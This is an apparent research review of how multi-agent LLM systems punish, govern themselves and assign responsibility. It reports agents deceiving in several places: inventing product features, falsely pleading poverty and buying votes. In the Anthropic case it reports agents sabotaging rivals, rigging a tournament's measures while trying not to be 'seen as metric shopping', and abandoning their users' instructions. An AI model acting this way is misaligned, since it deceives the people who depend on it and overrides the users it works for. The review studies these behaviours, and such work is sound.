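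Groups with high levels of both traits punished most, but some of these groups punished everyone and others nobody. In two of the ten runs, nearly everyone cheated, and agents that punished cheating were punished because the others thought they were disrupting order. Horiguchi and colleagues call this a kind of metanorm, but unlike Axelrod's, it protects cheaters. It is a small example of Boyd and Richerson's point that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour. In another version of the experiment, the better-scoring agents passed on their traits, and moderately vengeful agents punished cheating until it disappeared. The experiment can't show that agents would punish without being asked, because the prompts told them how vengeful to be.

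Reasoning could help agents see when punishment is worthwhile, but it could also help them leave it to others. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied public goods games in which agents could use costly sanctions. According to Ng and Shen's summary, conventional models contributed 69% to 94%, while OpenAI's o1 and o3 reasoning models contributed 27% to 63% and wrote out reasons for free-riding. Tewolde and colleagues found a smaller difference in newer models, which defected with or without reasoning. They suspect this is because developers now train all their models on text written by reasoning models.

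### A penalty that worked only with a reminder

A marketplace can also impose the penalty itself, so that no agent loses anything by punishing another. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that write product listings and compete for buyers. Even when told to be honest, agents under competitive pressure invented 63% to 80% of the product features they added. The marketplace can't check every claim, and its only evidence is complaints, some of which are mistaken.

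Yang and colleagues' rule lowers a seller's reputation after each round by

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

- D is the share of buyers who complain.
- τ is a level of complaints that the rule forgives, about 7.5% in their tests, so that honest sellers don't suffer for mistaken complaints.
- r is the seller's current reputation, from 0 to 1.
- λ, about 3.6, makes the penalty larger for trusted sellers, because buyers check their claims less.
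- c sets the overall severity.

A seller with a 5% complaint rate loses nothing. At 17.5%, a seller with no reputation loses 0.1c and one with a perfect reputation loses 0.46c. Sellers with a worse reputation sell less, so the rule protects buyers even if the agent keeps lying. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a flat penalty.

The penalty alone barely changed what the agents wrote. They became more honest only when Yang and colleagues added a note after each fall in reputation. The note, which didn't mention honesty, told the agent to reconsider whatever might have lowered its reputation and sales. With a memory that kept the lesson available to the agents, the share of invented features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two open models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for two commercial models. A general note of the same length,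 shown at the same moments, had almost no effect.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the agents became honest out of self-interest. But they report that when the note appeared every round, agents became more honest even where lying carried no penalty. The note itself may therefore cause most of the increase in honesty, while the penalty determines when the note appears. The note also has to go into the seller's own agent, and an owner who profits from false listings would have little reason to install it unless the lost sales outweighed the gains from lying.

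### What would show that sanctions work

The mediation results are the most likely to hold for other agents, because mediation did well with six models in simple games and with another in a market, although all of those agents had selfish instructions. How often agents defect in a single round depends heavily on their stated goal. Whether punishment helps depends on the model, and some of the agents' readiness to punish or reform came from the prompt. None of the punishment experiments used a model released in 2026, so they are weak evidence about the agents companies are now deploying.

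Most of these experiments also combine the question of whether agents will give up points to punish others with the question of whether losing points changes an agent's later behaviour. An experiment could separate the two by having a program punish a random half of the agents that defect. If the punished agents then defected less than the others, the punishment would have changed their behaviour, whether or not any agent was willing to impose it.

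A third group should receive the same message about its conduct but lose nothing, to separate the effect of the loss from that of the reminder. The researchers should also vary the size of the loss and check whether the agents change their actions or only apologize. Anagnou and Salge suggest that tests of norms give some agents an explicit score and others an ordinary instruction. The researchers should do the same here, because agents that respond to lost points only when told to collect points may ignore sanctions in a real market.

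The last step would be to add the owners to the experiment. In some runs, they would see what their agents had earned and could rewrite the instructions or switch providers, while in others they could change nothing. If defection fell only when owners could make changes, the sanction would be working through the owners and wouldn't require the agents to respond to it themselves.

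## Who can enforce rules when no party trusts the others?

The mediator that did so well in Ng and Shen's market was part of the simulation, so it had no agents of its own to favour. Among real companies, somebody has to run the mediator, judge the complaints or keep the record of who did what. An operator that also has agents in the market could ignore its own agents' violations, delete the evidence and rule against its rivals' agents, possibly without the rivals ever knowing.

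Companies that don't trust each other can enforce rules among their agents in three ways. They can trust a central host, which may be one of them or an outsider. They can each keep a copy of a shared record and check every entry themselves. Or they can let the agents govern themselves, by voting on rules or electing a manager. In the experiments so far, a central host worked as long as it was honest. A shared record worked even when one company cheated, though only for rules that a program can check. Agents that governed themselves sometimes did better than agents without a government, but they rarely replaced a leader or voted to remove a member.

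### A town where nobody enforced the rules

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, built a simulated town with more than 40 places and 120 tools, and ran it for 15 days with each of five populations of ten agents. Four populations each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Agents died if they let their energy run out. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. Agents could propose laws at the town hall, where a law needed 70% of the votes to pass, and report crimes at the police station, but the reports had no effect.

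| Population | Alive after 15 days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | No punches, thefts or arson; 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Crimes kept accumulating until the end |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Violence and arson; all dead within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Little crime and no votes |
| Mixed | 3 | Crimes rose quickly and then levelled off |

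An agent's neighbours seemed to affect its behaviour. Crimes made up 4.6% of actions in the all-Grok town but 0.4% of the Grok agents' actions in the mixed one. Claude agents committed no crimes in the all-Claude town and three in the mixed one. These comparisons rest on very few agents, though, and two Gemini agents committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 crimes. Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times but published figures from one run of each.

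Enforcing the rules might not have saved the towns that died out. Hyland-Wood and colleagues concluded from the published logs that the deaths came from lack of energy rather than from crime. The GPT-5-mini town died out with hardly any crime. The crime figures for the peaceful Claude town did not include 18 confirmed cases in which an agent begged others for credits by falsely claiming to have none.

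### How a shared record can refuse an action or prove it

Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town using CoordX, their own system for keeping shared records, to find out what enforcement would change. Each action becomes an entry with a digital signature, which proves whose agent wrote it, and nobody can alter the entry afterwards. A short signed document called a type defines which entries are valid. Every party applies the type for itself, so it doesn't have to trust a server or anyone else's software (Hyland-Wood, Ewin and Robinson, 2026, *CoordX Types*). The rules must be simple enough that the check always finishes.

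Suppose companies A, B and C share a record, and one of C's agents tries to steal credits. The agent signs an entry that names the stealing tool. A's and B's computers each check the entry, find that the type doesn't allow that tool, and refuse the entry, which prevents the theft.

The companies could instead punish theft after it happens. If the victim reports it, the signed entry proves who did it, and the companies penalize the thief. This kind of deterrence works only if the risk of a penalty changes what agents do.

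A record alone does neither of these things. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues had agents sign every action but never used the signatures, the town was no more stable than before.

### Prevention stopped the crimes, but penalties didn't stop the main offender

Hyland-Wood and colleagues carried out four studies with 79 runs in November 2026. Each run put ten Grok agents in the town for two or three simulated days. In the first three studies, a single honest program ran the town.

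When the type blocked all four crime tools (punching, intimidating, stealing and arson), none of the agents' 124 attempts at crime succeeded in eight runs. In one of these runs, the town still collapsed because its agents ran out of energy. In other runs, the type allowed a limited number of each crime. The agents never exceeded the limits, but in one run they used up their allowance of intimidation and turned to punching. A type therefore has to cover every harmful action, including ones that agents haven't tried yet.

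Deterrence failed at first. In the second study, towns with penalties had *more* crime than towns with no enforcement: 267 and 260 crimes over five runs, compared with 191. Agents had to walk to the police station to report a crime, and few did. The third study let them report from anywhere and compared two kinds of proof:

| | Proof from witnesses | Proof from the signed record |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 154 | 118 |
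| Reports | 50 | 39 |
| Reports proven | 21 (42%) | 36 (92%) |
| Penalties followed by another crime by the same agent | 18 of 21 | 31 of 36 |

The gap between 42% and 92% is largely built into the design, which did not require witnesses to convince anyone. Without the signed record, the program randomly decided whether to uphold a report that matched a real crime, using probabilities from New South Wales police figures, such as 48.6% for intimidation and 21.1% for theft. With the record, it upheld every such report.

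The cause of the lower number of crimes is unclear. One group's instructions said that a reported crime "is always proven", while the other's said only that it "may be proven". Telling agents that crimes would always be proven could have reduced crime by itself, even without a record to back it up.

Penalties had no visible effect on the agents that received them. Half of the repeat offences came within about one simulated hour. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 penalties and committed 86% of the crimes. Anchor had instructions in its profile to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated a report as more of the conflict it wanted.

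Crime also still paid. An act of intimidation earned 80 points of Influence, which raised an agent's wages, and a proven report cost the offender 210. If other agents report a share r of crimes and a share q of those reports succeeds, the expected cost of a crime is

210 × r × q

Intimidation stops being worthwhile when the expected penalty exceeds 80 Influence. If proof is certain, this requires agents to report more than 38% of crimes. At the witness rate of 48.6%, it requires them to report more than 78%. They reported about a third, so even an agent that cared only about Influence would have kept intimidating others. The study therefore can't show that agents in general ignore penalties.

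Reporting was also risky, since offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. The court in Ng and Shen's market did worse than no court at all. It had good evidence, because it checked complaints against a public ledger. But an agent that paid to complain lost another 2 points if the court found the complaint invalid, and Ng and Shen think this put victims off. Prevention avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone coming forward.

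### What happens when the host cheats

In the fourth study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the ten agents among three companies. Company C, which owned Anchor, either hosted the town by itself or shared the record with A and B. In half of the runs, C also cheated by letting its own agents commit crimes, deleting those crimes from its log, and having one of its agents file a false report every four hours against an innocent agent of A or B.

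| Who enforced the rules | Crimes by C's agents | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|
| C as an honest host | 0 | None filed |
| C as a cheating host | 71 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared record, C honest | 0 | None filed |
| Shared record, C cheating | 0 | 0 of 55 |

The cheating host also rejected all 42 genuine complaints, 15 of which came from its own agents. With the shared record, C's word about its own agents didn't count. An action took effect only if every company except the agent's own accepted it, and a report succeeded only if every company except the accused agent's own found the crime in its copy of the record.

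These results follow from the rules of the experiment, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues treated them as checks that the software worked. They didn't know in advance how agents would react to a dishonest host, but they expected the victims to give up on reporting or to strike back. The victims did neither. Complaints from A's and B's agents rose from 3 on the first day to 24 on the second, although none had succeeded. No agent proposed removing one of C's agents from the town. One possible reason is that all agents had been told in their instructions that the town refused crimes and proved reports, which was false under the cheating host.

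The shared record protected A and B against one set of tricks. Every other company had to accept an action, so C could have blocked honest actions by A and B, but it never tried. Two companies could also have falsely accused the third of a crime, but an outside court could expose the lie by asking to see the signed entry.

The study also compared two extremes, a host that kept the only log and a shared record that gave everyone a full copy. A simpler arrangement would keep the host but have each company store signed copies of its own dealings. If the host deleted an entry, the companies' copies would still be evidence of it. Nobody has tested whether this would protect companies almost as well as the shared record.

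### What a signature can't settle

All 79 runs used one Grok model, which Hyland-Wood and colleagues chose because Grok's town had been the most violent. One profile committed most of the crimes, and it might not do so with another model. In the mixed town of Emergence World, the agent Anchor ran on Gemini and committed 3 of the 237 crimes. The agents in the four studies could not attack the record itself. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also designed the system they were testing, although they registered their plans in advance and published every run.

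A more lasting limit is that a type can check which tool an agent uses, but not whether a permitted message is misleading or part of a plot. The three hardware shops would have this problem because each agent only posts prices, and every price is a valid entry. A type could enforce a maximum price, but somebody would have to set it. The shops would also have to give outsiders, such as their customers or a regulator, a say in what counts as valid, since the shops benefit from the high price.

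A valid signature also doesn't make a statement true. *From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026) describes an airline's agent that has to find rooms for stranded passengers in three competing hotels. If a hotel signs a confirmation, the airline can prove that the hotel promised the rooms but not that it set them aside, because the hotel controls its own booking system. In the simulated town, by contrast, the entry and the action were the same thing, so if an entry was refused, the action didn't happen.

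The hotels also don't want their rivals to see what they charge. Eberhardt and Habiba found that each hotel could therefore see only its own dealings with the airline, while the airline could see all three hotels' dealings. The shared record becomes three private channels, one between the airline and each hotel, so no hotel can check how the airline treated the others. A shared record works best when every party can see all of it, which competitors seldom want.

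### Do agents choose good rules and good leaders?

If companies can't agree on a host or on a list of forbidden actions, they could leave the rules to their agents. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, tested this with models from six providers. Five agents, each given 20 tokens per round, played a public goods game, in which contributing helps the group but costs the contributor. One agent was the manager, who could see what each agent gave and spend tokens to punish or reward. In most versions, the agents elected a manager every five rounds.

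The best evidence that a manager helps comes from groups that mixed models from five providers. With an elected manager, agents contributed something in 99% to 100% of cases. Without one, that figure fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mix that included Qwen, and barely changed in the one that didn't. Seyedin and colleagues also report that a manager raised cooperation among Grok agents from 16% to 100%, but the agents with a manager could talk to one another and the agents without one could not. Talking may explain much of that increase, since it raised cooperation from 4.5% to 95% in a separate comparison of Grok agents without a manager.

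Elections rarely replaced the manager. This happened in none of the 27 elections in groups running on a single model, and in 4 of the 48 in mixed groups. The opposition usually split its votes among several candidates, which let the incumbent win. The low turnover isn't necessarily a failure, because nearly everyone was cooperating and the voters may have been satisfied. A stricter test would be to put a bad manager in charge of a group and see whether the voters remove them.

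A clearer weakness was that more models tried to buy votes when the manager was paid. Without a salary, only Claude and Qwen agents privately offered favours for votes. With a salary of five tokens a round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok agents did so too, and only GPT-4o never did. The parties kept 18% of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace to the end. The researchers ran each set-up only five times and did not report how much the results varied between runs, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

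Agents can also write the rules themselves. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) had five agents share a simulated lake for up to 12 rounds. Each agent needed 7 units of fish a round. After each catch, the remaining fish doubled, up to the lake's capacity. The agents could propose laws as short computer programs, such as a limit on catches or a transfer from rich to poor. Other software tested each law on a copy of the lake and showed voters the effects. Laws approved by a majority ran automatically in every later round.

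When the lake could feed everyone, 75% of groups that could pass laws got through all 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of groups that couldn't. The difference is promising, but it was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for six comparisons. When the lake could feed only four agents, lawmaking made almost no difference, and starvation was avoided by one of the 40 groups with laws and none of those without. Starting with a shared reserve of 100 units raised the number to 11 of 40.

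Agents often proposed removing an agent but rarely voted for it. To find out why, Rehm varied the preview that voters saw of one law. When the preview named the agent to be removed, 8.3% voted in favour. When the removal would happen only in a later round and the preview named no agent, 54.7% did. Two thirds of the voters mentioned the removal in their explanations, so they hadn't simply overlooked it.

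Expulsion is the strongest penalty a self-governing group has, so this reluctance could weaken enforcement. But the agents on Rehm's ballot had broken no rule. Support for removing another agent fell by 28 percentage points when a note said that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a warning. The agents may therefore be more willing to expel an offender than to remove an innocent member.

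The preview also brings back the problem of the host, because whoever runs the software that describes a law to the voters can influence whether it passes. Since the laws are programs, each company could run them on its own computer and prepare its own preview, which would combine self-government with a shared record.

### A tournament on the winner's terms

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that created an institution without being asked to. Three copies of the same model had orders to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. They usually assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging one another's work. Some locked the others out of the system.

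Agents running on Claude Mythos 5 ended 98% of their 120 conflicts with a truce. In several of these, they agreed to a tournament that the fastest version of the program would win. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents accepted the result and abandoned their instructions.

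The tournament ended a destructive conflict without a host or an outside judge, and the losing agents kept their word. But the choice of measures largely decided the winner, and an agreement made only by the agents would have denied two of the three users what they had asked for. If the users had been competing companies, the two that lost could reasonably have asked who authorized their agents to concede.

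None of the experiments in self-government gave voters different owners. A company's agents would probably vote together, and the company could gain votes by adding agents. Giving each company one vote would prevent that, but the companies would have to agree on this rule before the agents could start governing.

### What a trial among real companies would need

Eberhardt and Habiba have designed a trial but not run it. It would compare a shared record with ordinary signed messages, using the same controls on spending and reservations in both. It would test whether an agent that joins late or restarts after a failure can work out what the parties agreed. This would show whether the record is useful, but only within a group that already trusts its members.

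A trial of enforcement would need companies with something to lose. A group of airlines and hotels could randomly assign real bookings to three systems: a host run by one of them, the same host with every company keeping signed copies, and a full shared record. A separate team would try to cheat at times unknown to the others, sometimes as the host and sometimes as two colluding companies. The researchers would count the violations that got through, the innocent companies that paid penalties, and the honest bookings that the checks blocked. They would also need to find out whether any hotel learned a rival's prices. The full record would be worth using only if it did clearly better than the host with signed copies.

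Penalties should fall on the companies that own the agents, because they can rewrite or replace an agent that keeps breaking the rules. The most convincing evidence that agents can govern themselves would be the largest company letting its agents obey a rule that cost it money and passed despite their votes against it.

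## Can a joint outcome be traced to those who caused it?

People can penalise the right company only if they can tell whose agent caused the harm. That was easy in the simulated town, where a theft was one agent's act and the signed record showed who did it. At the guesthouse, the scald came from three agents' ordinary acts, and no single log entry would have looked like an offence. Mathematical results limit how people can divide responsibility for such outcomes, but they rule out less than their titles suggest. The practical limits are more serious, because the best tracing methods need a complete record and the ability to rerun every agent, and rival companies have little reason to provide either.

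### Outcomes that nobody is responsible for

Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, asked whether a group can make decisions in a way that always leaves somebody responsible. They hold a person responsible for an outcome if the person can plan and tell right from wrong, their conduct helped to cause the outcome, and they could have chosen something less likely to contribute to it.

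If nobody meets these conditions, the outcome is a responsibility void, also called a responsibility gap. Suppose two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. Two places are equally likely, and each friend goes to a different one. Neither is responsible for the missed meeting, because neither had an option with a better chance of success. Two companies' agents can fail in the same way if they have to pick a date format before exchanging any messages.

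Responsibility is fragmented when different people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. In an example from Braham and van Hees, a hiring committee splits its votes evenly between Ben, Alice and Charlie, and the chair's vote decides for Ben. Ben and Alice work in the same field, and Charlie works in another. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the choice of field but not for hiring a man, and the reverse is true of the member who voted for Charlie.

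Their main result is that, for a large class of decision procedures, ruling out both voids and fragmentation requires a dictator, meaning someone who can force any possible outcome whatever the others do. Where no party has that control, the agents' owners therefore have to accept one or the other. Fragmentation is much easier to accept, because a void would leave the guest at the guesthouse with nobody to sue. Under fragmentation, Company Y would answer for the open valve and Company Z for the hot tank, and joint and several liability could still let the guest collect the whole loss from either.

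Whether an outcome is a responsibility void also depends on how strictly one defines responsibility. Jiang and Naumov count a party as responsible only if it could have guaranteed that the harm wouldn't happen, whatever the others did. Suppose two factories each have 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish in a river. Factory A dumps its load, and then Factory B does the same. A couldn't have guaranteed that the fish would live, since B might have dumped anyway, and the fish were already dead by the time B acted. By this definition neither factory is responsible, although A killed the fish.

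However, A could have made sure that someone would be responsible for the result. If A had held back, B alone would have decided whether the fish lived. A is therefore responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for the harm. Jiang and Naumov prove that if n parties each act once, in a fixed order, and know what the earlier ones did, someone is always responsible at one of the first n levels. The first level is responsibility for the harm, the second is responsibility for the fact that nobody is responsible at the first, and so on.

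Changing when each agent acts can remove some voids. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives an example in which judges disqualify a dance team unless a woman and a man wear the same colour. If Ann, Bob and Charles choose their costumes at the same time, none of them can guarantee a match. If Ann chooses last and can see the two men's costumes, she alone is responsible for a mismatch. Company Z's agent also acted last, but it couldn't see the valve. Giving the last agent in a chain all the relevant information would let one party prevent the harm.

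This doesn't always work. If two parties must both approve something, either can block it, but neither can guarantee approval, whatever order they decide in. There is also no efficient general method for checking a large system for voids, unless widely believed conjectures about computation are false.

### Why shares based on foresight may not add up

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, set out a more sweeping limit, which they call the Accountability Incompleteness Theorem. They divide the responsibility for an outcome into shares, one for each person or agent, and require the shares to satisfy four axioms:

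- **Attributability:** a party can have a share only if its conduct affected the outcome.
- **Foreseeability bound:** a party's share can't exceed the probability of the outcome, given what the party did and what it knew at the time.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one party's share is above some minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem concerns feedback loops that contain both people and AI agents. In one of their examples, a diagnostic agent informs a treatment agent, which sends a recommendation to a doctor, who sends new findings back to the diagnostic agent. They score each agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. The first measures how often the agent acts in ways its human supervisor would not approve, and the second measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's.

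Let a be the lowest score in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can foresee the loop's outcome with a probability above 1 − a, because part of what the agents do is hidden from everyone else. By the foreseeability bound, no share can then be larger than 1 − a. Parties outside the loop can have no share, because they didn't affect the outcome. If the loop has n members, the shares add up to at most n(1 − a), and completeness requires them to reach 1. This is possible only if

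a ≤ 1 − 1/n

where n is the size of the smallest such loop. The threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two, about 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten.

They work through an example of a trading system whose smallest loop has three members and whose score is 0.621. Each member can bear up to 0.379 of the responsibility, so the three can bear up to 1.137 together, which is enough to cover all of it. If the score rises to 0.7, each can bear only 0.3, which leaves a tenth of the responsibility unassigned. They also ran the calculation on 3,000 randomly generated systems, but they acknowledge that this tests only whether the model is internally consistent.

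The foreseeability bound is the weak point. Suppose a driver glances at a phone for a few seconds, which carries a 2% chance of causing a crash, and causes one. The bound limits the driver's share of the responsibility to 2%, and since nobody else could foresee the crash any better, most of the responsibility is assigned to no one. The axioms therefore conflict even in a case with no AI agent and no loop, where Tibebu and Shemtaga hold that all four can be met. Courts instead treat foreseeability as a threshold. They ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen this kind of harm, and if so, the defendant can be liable for all of the harm.

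The limit of 1 − a is also doubtful, because someone who knows that a setup ends in harm nine times out of ten can foresee the harm with 90% confidence, even if they can't predict what any one agent will do.

Strict liability removes the foreseeability bound. If a rule makes Company X pay the whole loss because its agent helped to cause the scald, the company's share is 1, which satisfies the other three axioms. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to strict liability, and it matters mainly to someone who wants to divide moral blame in proportion to foresight.

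It also leaves out the hardest cases so far. At the guesthouse, the work passed down a chain and never came back to a person, so there was no loop. The three shops' pricing agents do form a loop, but it contains no people unless the shopkeepers keep adjusting their agents in response to the prices. Tibebu and Shemtaga add that more transparency can't help as long as the agents' autonomy stays the same. But by their measure, an agent whose beliefs become easier to predict is less autonomous, so transparency can bring a system back under the threshold.

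### How close each party came to making the difference

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a different measure in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). It gives each party a degree of responsibility from 0 to 1 for how close its act came to making the difference. Let k be the smallest number of other acts that would have to change before changing this party's act would prevent the outcome. The degree is then

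1 / (k + 1)

If the party's act could never make the difference, the degree is 0.

Suppose two agents each order a machine to start while a worker is inside it, and either order would be enough to start it. Cancelling one order would save the worker only if the other were also cancelled. One other change is therefore needed before either agent's order makes a difference, so k is 1 and each agent's degree of responsibility is one half. Under the usual test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the act, neither agent would be responsible.

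Suppose a committee approves a harmful plan by 11 votes to 0. If one member switches, the plan still passes by 10 to 1. That member's vote would be decisive only if five others had already switched, making the count 6 to 5. So k is 5, and each member's degree of responsibility is one sixth.

These numbers look like shares of a bill, but they aren't. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, who built a tracing system on this measure, point out that degrees needn't add up to 1:

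| Outcome | Degree of each contributor | Sum of degrees | Each degree divided by the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two orders, either one enough | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Two orders, both needed | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Vote of 11 to 0 | 1/6 | 1.83 | 1/11 |
| Vote of 6 to 5 | 1 | 6 | 1/6 |
| Guesthouse, all three agents needed | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |

If Companies X, Y and Z each paid their degree times the loss, the guest would receive €270,000 for a loss of €90,000. Dividing each degree by the sum of the degrees makes the payments add up to the loss, but it loses what the degrees were meant to show. In the first two rows, each agent then gets half, although either agent could have prevented the harm alone in the second row and neither could in the first. A court that wants shares needs another rule, such as equal division or division by fault.

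### Three answers for the same high price

For the three shops, the degree depends on how the authority defines the harm. Suppose all three charge €120 for a drill that would cost €80 in a competitive market. Each could have charged €80.

If the harm is that customers can't buy the drill anywhere for less than €100, any one shop could have prevented it by cutting its price, so each has a degree of 1. If the harm is an average price above €100, one cut would lower the average only to €107, but two would lower it to €93, so each shop has a degree of one half. If the harm is that at least one shop charges more than €100, all three would have to cut their prices, so each has a degree of one third.

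All three definitions treat the shops equally. But in Lee's simulated markets, one model's agents did the most to keep prices up, and another's earned the most. The calculation doesn't reflect this because it uses only the final prices, not how the market reached them.

It also holds the rivals' prices fixed, which is unrealistic for agents that react to one another. It would be better to rerun the whole market with one agent replaced by a competitive seller, and then with two replaced. If replacing one left the price high and replacing any two brought it down, each agent would have a degree of one half. This requires the ability to run the agents again.

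### How often current methods find the right agent

Most research on tracing uses language models to read an agent team's log and identify which agent caused a failure. In 2025 Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published Who&When, a benchmark of 184 logs from failed tasks, each labeled with the agent that made the decisive mistake and the step where it happened. Du and Chen report that the best methods identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

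Du and Chen repeated the test in 2026 with Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model. It identified the responsible agent in 51.1% of cases and the responsible step in 33.7%, using the best of the three published prompting methods for each task. Stronger models may do better.

A higher score wouldn't be enough to support liability, though, because each log is labeled with a single culprit, so a method can score perfectly while missing part of the cause. In 58.7% of the logs, Du and Chen found an agent whose role was to check or direct the work but which stayed silent through the decisive error and wasn't the labeled culprit.

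Language models also tend to name someone even when nobody is at fault. Du and Chen gave Qwen 300 simulated accidents without a culprit and offered "NONE" as an answer, but it named a culprit in every run. Newer models might make this mistake less often, but a company accused on this kind of evidence would have good reason to object.

### Running the agents again without the suspected message

Audita, Du and Chen's system, needs more evidence than a log. Each agent signs every message it sends, lists the earlier messages it is acting on, and states the effect that the message should have. The messages go into a sealed record much like CoordX's. After an accident, Audita works in six steps:

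1. The operator defines the harm as a precise condition, such as shower water above 50°C.
2. Audita follows the citations back from the harm to find the messages that led to it.
3. It discards any message whose effect never happened, such as an order to a valve that was locked.
4. It calculates a degree of responsibility for each remaining party. A missing message can also count as a cause if an agent had a duty to send it.
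5. It runs the agents again with the suspected cause changed, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by a set amount.
6. It checks each agent's conduct against duties that the operator registered in advance. An agent is culpable only if it contributed to the harm and broke one of its duties.

Du and Chen tested this on a team of agents that solved school maths problems. A planner passed each problem to three solvers, another agent combined their answers, and a verifier checked the result. Du and Chen planted faults, and 138 of the 145 failures had joint causes, usually a solver that made the error and the combining agent that should have caught it. They then measured how far each method's degrees were from the correct ones, where 0 is perfect. Audita's error was 0.159. The error was 0.223 for a method based on the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and divides credit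 among contributors, and 0.589 for a language model that read the log.

Audita made no errors on a set of simulated robot accidents, but Du and Chen derived the correct answers with the same measure that Audita calculates. The result confirms that the system works as designed, but it doesn't show that a court would agree with the answers. The tests used only simulations, not physical robots or agents in commercial use.

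The protection against cheating may matter more to companies that don't trust one another. When Du and Chen forged messages in an unsigned copy of the record, they framed an innocent agent in all 450 attempts. Forging messages in the signed record changed nothing. Deleting messages made the verdict less precise, but Audita flagged each deletion and identified the author of the missing message.

An agent can still frame another without forging anything, by waiting for a harmless message from its victim and doing something dangerous only when that message appears. The victim's message is then a cause of the harm, because the harm wouldn't have happened without it. In 600 simulated incidents, this trick always raised the victim's degree to 1. Audita never found the victim culpable, because the victim had broken no duty, and it also identified the agent behind the trick.

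A weakness of strict liability is that the framed company would have to pay, because liability depends only on causation. Audita's evidence could help that company recover the money from the one that framed it. A rule based on duties avoids this problem but can leave the victim without compensation. In the guesthouse case, Audita would probably find that all three agents contributed. If nobody had registered a duty to report an open valve, it would find none of them culpable.

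Du and Chen prove that if an agent that follows its duties can still make an honest mistake, no check based on the record alone can both clear every agent that kept its duties and catch every harmful error.

### What breaks when the agents belong to rivals

Audita's guarantees depend on three assumptions, and each is harder to meet across providers. The first is that an auditor can re-run every agent exactly, which requires fixed model weights, fixed random choices, and a server that runs only the replays, one at a time. Agents that run on a commercial provider's hosted model don't meet these conditions. The provider may update or withdraw the model before a case reaches court, and a rival may refuse to let the auditor run its agent. The auditor can repeat an inexact replay many times and report a probability, but this is weaker evidence and still requires access to a similar model.

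Audita also assumes that agents influence one another only through recorded messages. That assumption fails for the three shops' agents, which influence one another only through posted prices, and at the guesthouse, where one agent's valve setting affected another agent's plan through the plumbing. Du and Chen measured the effect of such gaps by moving 31% of the coordination outside the record. Audita then missed some of the responsibility but accused no innocent agent in 1,200 trials. A victim would therefore lose part of the case, but an innocent company would still be safe from blame.

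The last assumption is that nobody steals a signing key. A thief can use a stolen key to sign messages as another company's agent. A company could also falsely claim a theft to disown its agent's messages. Agents don't always respect the limits on credentials either, as the loss of PocketOS's database showed.

Registering duties would probably cause the most argument. When Du and Chen kept the facts the same and changed only the standard of conduct, the verdict on who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. A single factory owner can write the duties for every machine, but Companies X, Y and Z had never heard of one another before their agents met. They would need an industry standard or a law that set the duties in advance.

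Audita also can't handle losses that build up gradually, such as a year of slightly inflated prices, because it needs a specific moment at which the harm occurs. Its calculation time doubles with each additional suspect and is about a second for eight. That is fast enough for a guesthouse but would be too slow for a market with hundreds of agents.

### An alarm for harmful norms

When a harm builds up over time, an authority might prefer to catch it early. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) describes a system that monitors a group of agents for harmful norms, identifies the agents most responsible and changes their behaviour. The designers have to choose in advance which norms to look for and how to measure each one. Unfairness, for example, could be measured by how unequally rewards are distributed among the agents.

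The alarm adds up evidence that the number has risen. After each step, the system updates a running total S:

S = max(0, S + Z − μ − δ)

where Z is the latest measurement, μ is its normal level and δ is an allowance for random variation. The alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold. With a normal level of 0.20, an allowance of 0.05 and a threshold of 1, a rise to 0.45 adds 0.20 per step and sets off the alarm after five steps. A steady rise to 0.24 never does, because it stays within the allowance.

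Alqithami tested the system on up to 500 simulated agents that learned by trial and error. When some agents began to misbehave on purpose, the system typically raised an alarm after 71 steps. With a tenth of the agents misbehaving, the agent it ranked as most responsible was a real offender in 97% of the cases where it could produce a ranking.

Changing the group's behaviour was harder. The system reduced violations in 96% of the settings tested, but typically by only about 12%. In one group of 50 agents sharing a resource, the rate of violations fell from 75% to 63%. An earlier version of the work, *Adaptive Accountability in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Alqithami, 2025), reported that interventions prevented harmful collusion or hoarding in more than 90% of settings, which sounds much stronger than these reductions.

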